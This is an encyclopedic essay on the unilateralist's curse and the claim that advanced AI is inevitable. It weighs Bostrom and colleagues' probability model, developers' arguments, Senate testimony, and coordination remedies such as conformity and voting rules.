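# The unilateralist's curse and the claim that someone will always build advanced AI

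## The unilateralist's curse and the claim that AI is inevitable

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is one of the most common arguments in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Developers use it to explain why they keep building systems they consider dangerous, and opponents of a pause use it to argue that a pause would achieve nothing. In a 2025 essay for the newsletter Obsolete, Garrison Lovely reports that people inside the AI laboratories add that someone else would build it less responsibly. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, consoled himself with the argument as "the normal excuse" for work he had come to regret. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, lists the inevitability of AI among the assumptions that ran through the testimony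 and the senators' replies.

The many-actors premise is that so many parties can build advanced AI that at least one of them will. The inevitability claim, which people infer from this premise, is that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one actor, or any feasible group of actors, decides. An actor here is a company, state or group that can build it without the others' consent.

The claim that someone will always build advanced AI assumes that many actors could build it. If only one laboratory could, its refusal would be enough to prevent it, and the argument would fail. With two capable laboratories, the outcome is uncertain. With hundreds, it starts to look very likely that at least one would go ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, lists AI laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as independent actors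 and calls their number "large and growing". It also acknowledges that counting them all together is a choice, since only a few laboratories work at the frontier.

Philosophers have studied this situation in general, not specifically for AI. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful projects to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can start them on its own judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with a hypothetical example of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the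 drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless, and the nation that acts might even be right. But of the twenty separate judgments, only the most favourable has any effect, and it is the one most likely to be too favourable.

Bostrom and colleagues use the introduction of rabbits to Australia as their historical example. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had some rabbits sent over from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. In their account, many other settlers could have done the same, and one misjudgment was enough for the rabbits to overrun the country.

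Later genetic work supports the main point of this story but complicates the rest. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 187 rabbits from several countries. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 fell into one closely related group, which the researchers traced to the 24 animals that reached Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. Within fifty years rabbits had covered an area thirteen times the size of their native range in Spain, Portugal and their surroundings. But settlers had been importing rabbits since 1788. Those were mostly domestic breeds, and they either failed to establish themselves in the wild or stayed close to where people had released them. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, and wild rabbits were hard to get. The case therefore fits the curse less neatly than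 the usual telling suggests, since many people introduced rabbits and Austin's did the damage across the continent because they were different from the others.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues turn the idea into a small probability model in which N actors consider the same project. The project's true value, V*, measures how good or bad it would be for everyone, and a negative V* means harm. No actor knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error that is independent of the other actors' errors. Each actor proceeds if their estimate is positive and otherwise does nothing. The project happens if at least one actor proceeds.

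Now take a harmful project, so that V* lies below zero. An actor makes the wrong choice when its estimate comes out above zero all the same. For that to happen, its error has to exceed −V*, which is simply the distance from the true value up to zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that any given actor wrongly proceeds is then

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that it holds back is 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, the chances multiply, and all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case somebody proceeds. The chance that at least one actor starts the harmful project is therefore

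P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Some numbers make the size of the effect plain. Let the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and let V* = −1, so that the project is harmful by about as much as a typical error. A single actor then misjudges it with probability 15.9%. That is a decent judge, right more than five times out of six. Put five such judges side by side, each free to act, and the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42.2%. In the remaining 57.8% of cases somebody starts a project that all five would reject if they knew its true value. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four actors. The exact figure for four is 49.9%, so strictly it takes the fifth.)

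The five overestimate the project's value as often as they underestimate it, but the group still leans heavily towards action because it takes only one of them to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), points out that if actors typically overrate a project, even a single actor may go ahead with something very harmful. It treats that as a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism can offset the curse in a small group but does not remove it, because as long as a large enough mistake remains possible, adding actors keeps raising the chance that somebody makes it.

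By contrast, independent actors rarely miss a good project. If V* were +1, the project would not happen only if all five actors underrated it badly enough to decline, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this point to AI and calls it the curse's "flipside": if a single state finds a way to handle the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it.

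How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues chose mostly irreversible examples, where the curse is strongest. They argue that a milder form remains when actions can be reversed, because undoing a mistake takes resources, the mistake may do harm before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may waste resources undoing each other's actions.

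### Auctions and juries

Economists knew of a similar problem, the winner's curse, long before the unilateralist's curse was described. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) recounts that in the early 1970s three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that companies which won US oil leases at auction were earning surprisingly low returns. The highest bid came from the company with the most optimistic estimate of the oil in the ground, but the true amount was probably nearer the average estimate.

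The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) explains the winner's curse with a raw diamond. Several dealers all want the stone for the price the cut diamonds will fetch, but their estimates of that price differ. The winner learns the unwelcome fact that everyone else thought the stone was worth less. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 prize in economics for work on auctions, showed that bidders protect themselves by offering less than their best estimate, and less still as their uncertainty grows. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same caution in their principle of conformity, under which actors facing the unilateralist's curse should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse.

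In the winner's curse, a bidder tries to benefit itself, and if it overpays, it bears the loss and can learn from it. In the unilateralist's curse, the actor is trying to do good for everyone, and everyone lives with the result. An auction with willing bidders also nearly always ends in a sale, whereas the unilateralist's situation can end with nobody acting, as it does in 42.2% of cases in the five-actor example. This second difference matters for any claim of inevitability.

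The claim that more judges make for worse decisions may seem odd, because one of the best-known results about groups suggests the opposite. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote on a two-way question becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty in very large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his proof assumes voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right.

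The five actors above meet those conditions, since each is right 84.1% of the time. If they decided by majority vote, they would start the harmful project only if at least three of them misjudged it, and the chance of that is 3.1%. With the same information, the chance that the project starts is 15.9% if one actor decides for all and 57.8% if each is free to act.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. They draw the contrast in terms of estimates, which is useful even though the theorem strictly concerns votes. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the true value, while its highest estimate rises further above it. In the five-actor example, the average is around the true value of −1. The highest of the five estimates is on average about 1.16 above that, which puts it just over zero and is enough for that actor to go ahead.

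### When one actor can block

The reverse of the curse is the spoiler case, in which any one actor can block a project, so the most pessimistic actor decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth. Hel, goddess of the underworld, agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

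The same mathematics applies with the sign reversed when each actor holds a veto. Five actors facing a good project with V* = +1 would block it 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues' modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They grant that some vetoes express national interests, but suggest that others may express sincere disagreement about what would be best for everyone. Governments at least defend them in those terms. The United States justified its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the resolution would impede peace talks.

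The unilateralist's curse also applies to treaties that every signatory must ratify. When many actors can each start a project, it is too likely to be started, and the same problem makes an agreement to prevent it too easy to block if the agreement needs everyone's consent.

### What the model takes for granted

The result is a piece of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is sound. Whether it describes AI depends on four assumptions.

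1. *The actors share a goal.* They all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether the project would bring it. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested actors can go wrong in two ways: what is good for them may be bad for everyone else, or they may overestimate even their own gain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the shared goal altogether. They model two rival states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. In part of their model both states race even though both acknowledge that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's winning more. Nobody there needs to have misjudged anything.

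2. *Their errors are independent.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring this from the mere fact that people do not influence one another. People who have never met still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, so they tend to be right together and wrong together. Shared error weakens the curse. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would amount to one actor, and the chance of a mistake would fall from 57.8% back to 15.9%.

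3. *One actor is enough.* Whoever decides to proceed can finish the job, and nobody else can stop it. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and questions how often this condition holds. If most cities could afford to cool the planet, he writes, it becomes "almost certain that someone will start it". Yet he finds it very unlikely that a city would really do so over the objections of the rest of the world, because states have built up habits and institutions for negotiating such things. He expects the curse to matter most where such protections are missing, and he names future AI as a case: a new technology, poorly regulated, with some chance of extreme harm.

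4. *The value does not depend on who acts.* Sulfate aerosols cool the planet equally whichever nation releases them. The rabbits already strain this assumption, since everything turned on which rabbits they were. The usual argument for building AI abandons it outright. A developer who says that others would build it "less responsibly" is saying that the same project is worth more in its own hands, and such a developer could think it best that nobody build the thing and still want to be first.

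If developers don't share a goal, or if it matters who wins, they may still build too much because of rivalry. A remedy that works on honest misjudgment might do nothing to prevent this.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process, which meant that a chain reaction, and an explosion of unprecedented power, might be possible. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he reckoned that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. He had spoken up because he expected someone else to build the bomb, but he later concluded that he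 had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake.

Supporters of the inevitability claim can draw on the formula, because P rises with every actor added and, with normally distributed errors, approaches 1. For a large enough N, the formula seems to prove that at least one actor will go ahead. But it assumes that the project is harmful, that every actor would refuse it if fully informed, and that whoever starts it does so by mistake, which makes it an odd reason for starting the project. The result also holds only if actors simply trust their own estimates, and they could adopt a different rule. This leaves open whether the unilateralist's curse proves that someone will always build advanced AI or undermines the argument for building it.

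## The case that someone will build it whatever any one developer does

In the unilateralist's curse, a harmful project goes ahead because somebody misjudges it. By contrast, developers who say that AI will arrive regardless usually think the rewards are so large that somebody will pursue them even if everyone understands the risks.

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made this case briefly in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence has tremendous benefits, gets cheaper to build each year and is part of the path technology is already on, and that "the number of actors building it is rapidly increasing". So stopping it, they argued, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They concluded, "So we have to get it right."

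They described stopping superintelligence as risky and difficult, which is a little weaker than calling it impossible. In the same post, they suggested the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. So they thought people could influence when superintelligence arrives, even if preventing it would be difficult.

OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, had already denied that stopping artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) was "possible or desirable". These are separate claims, since a hurricane is impossible to stop but nobody wants one. Arguments about AI tend to make both claims together because enormous benefits would support both, giving rivals a reason to keep building and everyone else a reason to be glad that they do.

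### Amodei's argument

The fullest recent statement of the view by the head of a leading developer is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Most of the essay is about the dangers of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it might be only a year or two away. He compared it to a country of 50 million geniuses appearing overnight, and wrote that a competent security official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century.

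Amodei nevertheless calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". His first reason is that the recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, he writes, and its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He then considers who might hold back:

- *One company.* "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."
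- *Every company in the democracies.* Suppose they all stopped or slowed down, by agreement or because the law required it. Authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".
- *The authoritarian countries as well.* The technology is worth so much, economically and militarily, and enforcement is so weak, that he does not see how anyone could convince them to stop.

This answers the reply that companies could jointly stop advanced AI from being built, even if no single company can. Each time the group that holds back gets larger, Amodei points to someone outside it who would still build it. Once the group includes everyone, there is nobody left to point to, so he argues instead that he cannot see how to get everyone to agree or how to enforce an agreement.

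He does think a "slight moderation" is possible. If democracies denied their rivals advanced chips and the equipment to make them, they could gain a few years' lead and use some of it to build more carefully. But he adds that even simple measures like this have met resistance in the United States, because AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year.

Amodei is well placed to judge how close his competitors are, though he also has a commercial interest in the answer. He does not estimate in this passage how much later they would arrive. Elsewhere in the essay, he is much harder on a similar argument, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power over humans. He objects that its proponents have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. His own case that AI is inevitable is also a forecast based on high-level incentives, though it may be a better one, since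 people have far more experience of how companies and governments respond to money and military advantage than of how AI systems will behave.

The forecast became narrower during 2026. In January, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. All three are reasons why a pause would be undesirable, but only the first bears on whether it is feasible, and only if those states would carry on during a pause.

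Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. The two agree that the United States should not let a determined China win, but disagree about whether to pause first and find out how determined China is.

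In December, International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reported Amodei's view that the United States should pause only if China does too. He put the chances of that at "very low" but added that "we should try", which makes sense only if the outcome is not quite inevitable.

Others in the industry have come to similar views. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing down together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", but he also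 called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". Both statements accept that a single developer can do little alone, but neither treats the pace of AI as beyond collective control.

### The argument from the history of technology

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, make a more sweeping claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay its arrival at the valley floor but can't prevent it.

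Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

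They also point out that isolated societies have ended up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Both civilisations had irrigated farmland, cities laid out in grids, currency, professional armies and officials who collected taxes.

These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. If Hall had given up in 1886, Héroult would still have found the process that year. Amodei needs this sort of evidence for his claim that other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast, although a list of famous inventions leaves out anything that people could have invented but did not. The Aztec comparison, in which societies arrived at the same technologies centuries apart, is evidence that those technologies tend to appear eventually, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

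Barnett and colleagues also discuss past attempts to restrict technologies. They think nuclear power was easy to hold back in the United States because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a serious advantage, so a single generation of restraint shows little. They expect prevention to fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

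They conclude from this that a company like theirs can only decide whether to speed up the revolution or leave others to start it. But a company that can speed it up can affect when it comes. They accept this, and they want to hasten it because they expect automation to bring enormous wealth and longer lives. That is a reason to build AI even if nobody else would.

### How the argument worked in the US Senate

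The argument appears in the Senate hearings on AI oversight, among people who could have passed laws. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach examined all six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages by theme and noted the assumptions behind them. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring huge benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the good of the country.

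William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Companies and researchers had published the algorithms widely, he said, and anyone could send the software anywhere "at the press of a button". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, saying there was no way to put the genie back. Leach presents such similarities as signs of the industry's influence on senators, but Booker cannot have picked this one up from Dally's testimony, which came at the third hearing.

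Altman, who runs OpenAI, contrasted building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" with giving society time to come to grips with the technology. He did not say outright that AI was inevitable, but Leach infers that he assumed it because he left out the option of not building it. The inference is reasonable, since Altman and his co-founders made much the same assumption openly in their own post that year.

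Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, used this idea to argue against a pause at the hearing where Amodei testified alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody trying to get to the gold, no rules and very few law enforcers.

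Blumenthal's gold rush has many independent actors, but in his account it is unstoppable because it lacks rules. He was predicting that Congress would not make those rules, though he and his colleagues had some power to make them. That is quite different from predicting what a foreign government will do. Leach similarly complains that belief in inevitability spares legislators the hard work of legislating.

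She also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so delicate that regulation could stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but America's lead is fragile, and Dally did warn about preserving the US lead. But in that case regulation threatens only the lead, so the argument is about who builds AI.

Leach's study is good evidence that the argument reached lawmakers and that an influential one used it. It is weaker evidence of how widely the witnesses and senators believed it, because she illustrates each theme with selected quotations and does not count how many people expressed it.

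### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Readers can easily confuse the inevitability claim with the older technological completion conjecture of Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who later described the unilateralist's curse. *The Future of Humanity* (2009) presents the conjecture that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

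According to the conjecture, neglecting a technology does not keep it out of reach forever. Researchers may arrive at the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". On this view, funding one field over another can change when a capability arrives but does not prevent it in the long run.

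Bostrom presents this as a conjecture that could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture is true only if no such ban succeeds.

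Unlike the many-actors argument, the conjecture does not depend on the number of actors and sets no date. It could be true in a world with a single research institute, provided the institute kept working for long enough. A fifty-year pause would also be consistent with it. Bostrom observes that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five. Similarly, someone could be confident that superintelligence will exist one day without knowing whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2300.

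Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. What happens may also depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and culture, and what individuals and institutions choose. People who want to slow AI down hope to change these things.

### The argument step by step

Developers rarely set the whole argument out in order. Put together from the versions above, it goes like this:

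1. Many actors can build advanced AI, or soon will be able to. (Factual)
2. At least one of them will want to, whatever the others decide. (Factual)
3. One is enough, because the others cannot stop it. (Factual)
4. So someone will build it. (Factual)
5. So if one developer abstains, that changes only who builds it. (Factual)
6. So that developer may build it. (Moral)

Supporters of the first step, on ability, point to falling costs and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the second, on motive, Amodei relies on how much there is to gain, as do Barnett and colleagues. The third is about enforcement, and OpenAI's founders had their surveillance regime in mind. The fourth step follows if all three are true of the same actor at the same time. If a government wants advanced AI but has no chips, and a company has the chips but declines to use them, neither builds it.

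Step 5 does not follow from step 4. Suppose one developer is ten years ahead of everyone else. If it abstains, someone will still build advanced AI, so step 4 holds. But the world gets ten more years to prepare, so abstaining changes much more than who builds it. Step 5 follows only if the other developers are close behind and would build much the same thing in much the same way.

This gap is easy to miss because "inevitable" changes meaning between the two steps. In step 4 it means "by someone, eventually", but in step 5 it has to mean "soon, whatever we do". Amodei makes both claims in consecutive sentences. He first says that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor. He can only mean eventually, since engineers built the first transistor in 1947 and he was still waiting for powerful AI almost eighty years later. He then says that other companies would build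 it nearly as fast, which is a claim about the near future. That claim needs separate evidence about how far behind the competitors are, which neither the transistor nor Bostrom's conjecture provides.

"Whatever we do" is just as ambiguous, because "we" may be one company, the US Congress, the democracies or the whole world. A company may be right that it cannot prevent advanced AI by abstaining, but that doesn't show that Congress can't prevent it, alone or together with the Chinese government. Blumenthal applied the argument to a legislature, though it works best for a single firm.

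The last step is the only moral one, so it needs a moral principle as well as facts, something like "it is permissible to do a harmful thing if someone else would otherwise do it with the same result." Many people would reject that principle in ordinary life. Most would say that a customs officer who takes a bribe does wrong even if the next officer would have taken it. But people who think only consequences matter may consider an act harmless if it changes nothing.

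Few leading developers justify their work by this permission alone. Many say that it matters who builds AI first and that they would do it more safely. Amodei writes that with a sizable number of capable actors "the 'how' matters enormously", and that Anthropic aimed from the start to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. This claim is stronger than step 6, and it contradicts the idea behind that step, that one builder is as good as another.

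Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely. A developer relying only on the six steps would have no reason to make that promise, since someone else would build the unsafe system anyway.

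## The case that the same premise calls for restraint

The premise that many developers could build advanced AI also supports restraint. If each of them could build something dangerous, and one misjudgment is enough, then "someone will build it" is a prediction that someone will make a mistake, which doesn't justify making it.

In the model, an extra willing actor does little good and mostly adds another chance of starting a bad project. With four actors who have the same typical error as before and are each prepared to go ahead alone, the chance that somebody starts a harmful project (V* = −1) is 49.9%. A fifth such actor raises it to 57.8%. For a good project (V* = +1), the fifth raises the chance only from 99.94% to 99.99%, because the other four were almost certain to start it anyway.

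One actor's decision matters less as the group grows. With twenty actors, at least one starts the harmful project 96.8% of the time, and if one withdraws, the figure is still 96.2%. Developers in a group that large are right to say that their own abstention would change little. But all twenty could raise their standards together. If each went ahead only when they estimated the project's value to be above 2, instead of above 0, at least one would start the harmful project 2.7% of the time, and would start a project as beneficial as this one is harmful 96.8% of the time. They would need to agree on the standard, but they wouldn't need to know one another's estimates.

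### The principle of conformity

The principle of conformity applies to anyone acting for the common good who belongs to a group in which any member can start or block a project alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways such a person can become sufficiently reluctant to act alone.

The most obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five actors pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would start the harmful project only 1.3% of the time. But sharing takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. The information itself may also be dangerous, as it would be if scientists had accidentally made HIV spread through the air and had to decide whether to publish. And people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence and reasoning.

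The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their current opinions are common knowledge among them. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this result helps much in practice, mainly because real people start from different assumptions.

Actors can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, much as bidders at an auction offer less than they think the prize is worth. Or they can keep their opinions and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought".

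### Reasoning from the decisive case

An actor's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise the project happens anyway. To correct their own estimate, the actor should therefore assume that everyone else has held back and ask what the project is probably worth in that case. The others presumably held back because they thought it was a bad idea, and they are about as good at judging it as the actor is.

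*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through this reasoning for five scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. In its example, publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. One scientist's favourable impression alone makes the odds 3 to 1 that publishing is good. In the decisive case, the other four have unfavourable impressions, each equally strong evidence the other way. One of these cancels out the favourable impression, and the other three leave odds of 27 to 1 against, or a 3.6% chance that publishing is good.

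The post also notes that if all five scientists reason like this, they all stay silent whatever they think. Their silence then reveals nothing about their opinions, so each scientist is back to relying on their own impression. To avoid this circularity, they need to be more reluctant to publish but not rule it out, so that silence is still some evidence against publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how reluctant actors should be. In their version, each actor goes ahead only if their estimate is above some threshold T. An actor facing a project of true value V holds back with probability F(T − V), so all N actors hold back with probability F(T − V)^N. The best threshold is the one that maximises

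∫ V · f(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

where f(V) is how common projects of each value are. In words, this takes the value of every possible project, weights it by how common such projects are and by the chance that somebody starts them, and adds up the results.

The best threshold is 0 for a single actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With two actors, an actor whose estimate is 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because the average project is worth nothing and the errors are as large as the real differences between projects. In the decisive case, the other actor's estimate was below 0.54, which lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. An actor exactly at the threshold therefore has no reason to prefer either choice.

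With four actors and V* = −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a harmful launch from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also lowers the chance that a good project with V* = +1 goes ahead, from 99.9% to 93.8%.

These exact thresholds rest on the strong assumptions that project values follow a bell curve centred on zero and that errors are independent, with the same spread as the values. Every actor must also know all this, how many others there are, and that they are using the same threshold. Nobody can measure the value of superintelligence on such a scale, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that real decisions rarely come with numbers like these. But the general lesson doesn't depend on exact figures. The more actors there are who could go ahead alone, the stronger the case each of them should require. People who believe AI is inevitable instead treat each additional rival as another reason to build.

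A developer could object that its choice isn't decisive because its rivals are already building. In the model, its choice then makes no difference, so it has no reason either to hold back or to build. A developer who still wants to build must think it matters who does, contrary to the model's assumption. The argument for restraint applies better to steps nobody has taken yet, such as training a system far more capable than any that exists.

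### Letting the group decide

Actors who want to let the group decide need a rule for doing so. Bostrom and colleagues start with a deliberately arbitrary one: of the people able to start the project, only the tallest may decide whether to start it. This rule removes the curse because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. But it ignores everyone else's judgment, and hardly anyone would agree to it.

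The table compares several rules for five actors, assuming that each judges the project independently and votes according to their own estimate.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good project (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| One designated actor decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
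| A majority decides | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |
| The average of the five estimates decides | 1.3% | 98.7% |

A majority vote works well because the group in effect follows its middle estimate, so a single very optimistic or pessimistic actor can't decide whether a project goes ahead. It works nearly as well as averaging the estimates, although each actor only has to vote yes or no.

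Requiring unanimity prevents almost every harmful launch, but it also stops most good projects because each actor has a veto, as in the spoiler case. If harmful and good projects are equally common and actors misjudge them at the rates in the table, unanimity is better than a majority vote when a harmful launch would be more than about 18 times as bad as missing a good one. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may well believe that a harmful launch would be that bad.

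The figure of 0.01% is also too optimistic if voters choose as though their own vote will decide the outcome. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous and finds that this rule can lead to many convictions of the innocent and acquittals of the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. Feddersen explains why in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007). A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everyone else has voted to convict. A juror who assumes that the others have good reasons may therefore vote to convict despite believing the defendant innocent, and if several jurors think this way, nobody is really checking the evidence.

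The reasoning that makes an actor hesitate to go ahead alone also makes an actor with a veto hesitate to use it. Feddersen cautions that the jury model is abstract and leaves out discussion among the jurors. He points out that if they shared everything they knew, the voting rule would no longer matter.

A vote also takes organising. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors could instead follow existing laws and customs where these already prevent people from acting alone, or could agree to wait until they have worked out a procedure, as American microbiologists did with genetic engineering in 1974. But if every developer obeys its own country's laws, the government with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it, so the curse applies to governments instead.

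Actors who can't communicate could each imagine a majority vote and go ahead only if they think it would pass. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so this works less well than a real vote. An imagined vote should still restrain the most optimistic actors, as long as they realise they are unusually optimistic.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rules give a vote to everyone able to carry out the project. These actors are often fairly easy to identify, but they may be a poor sample of informed opinion. Some people who could have developed the ability chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea, so the vote leaves out many of those who judged it most harshly.

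Self-selection makes a vote among potential developers a serious problem for AI. Building the most capable systems takes years of preparation and a great deal of money, and people who expect the result to be disastrous have an obvious reason not to start. In the extreme case, only people who favour the project become able to carry it out, and a vote among them will always be in favour. The result is little evidence about whether the project is good, because its opponents never became eligible to vote.

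There is also a moral objection to such a narrow vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom want to go ahead with a project that would affect millions of other people, almost all of them opposed. It seems wrong for two votes to settle the matter. They suggest that the electorate could include everyone the project would affect, or everyone competent to judge it.

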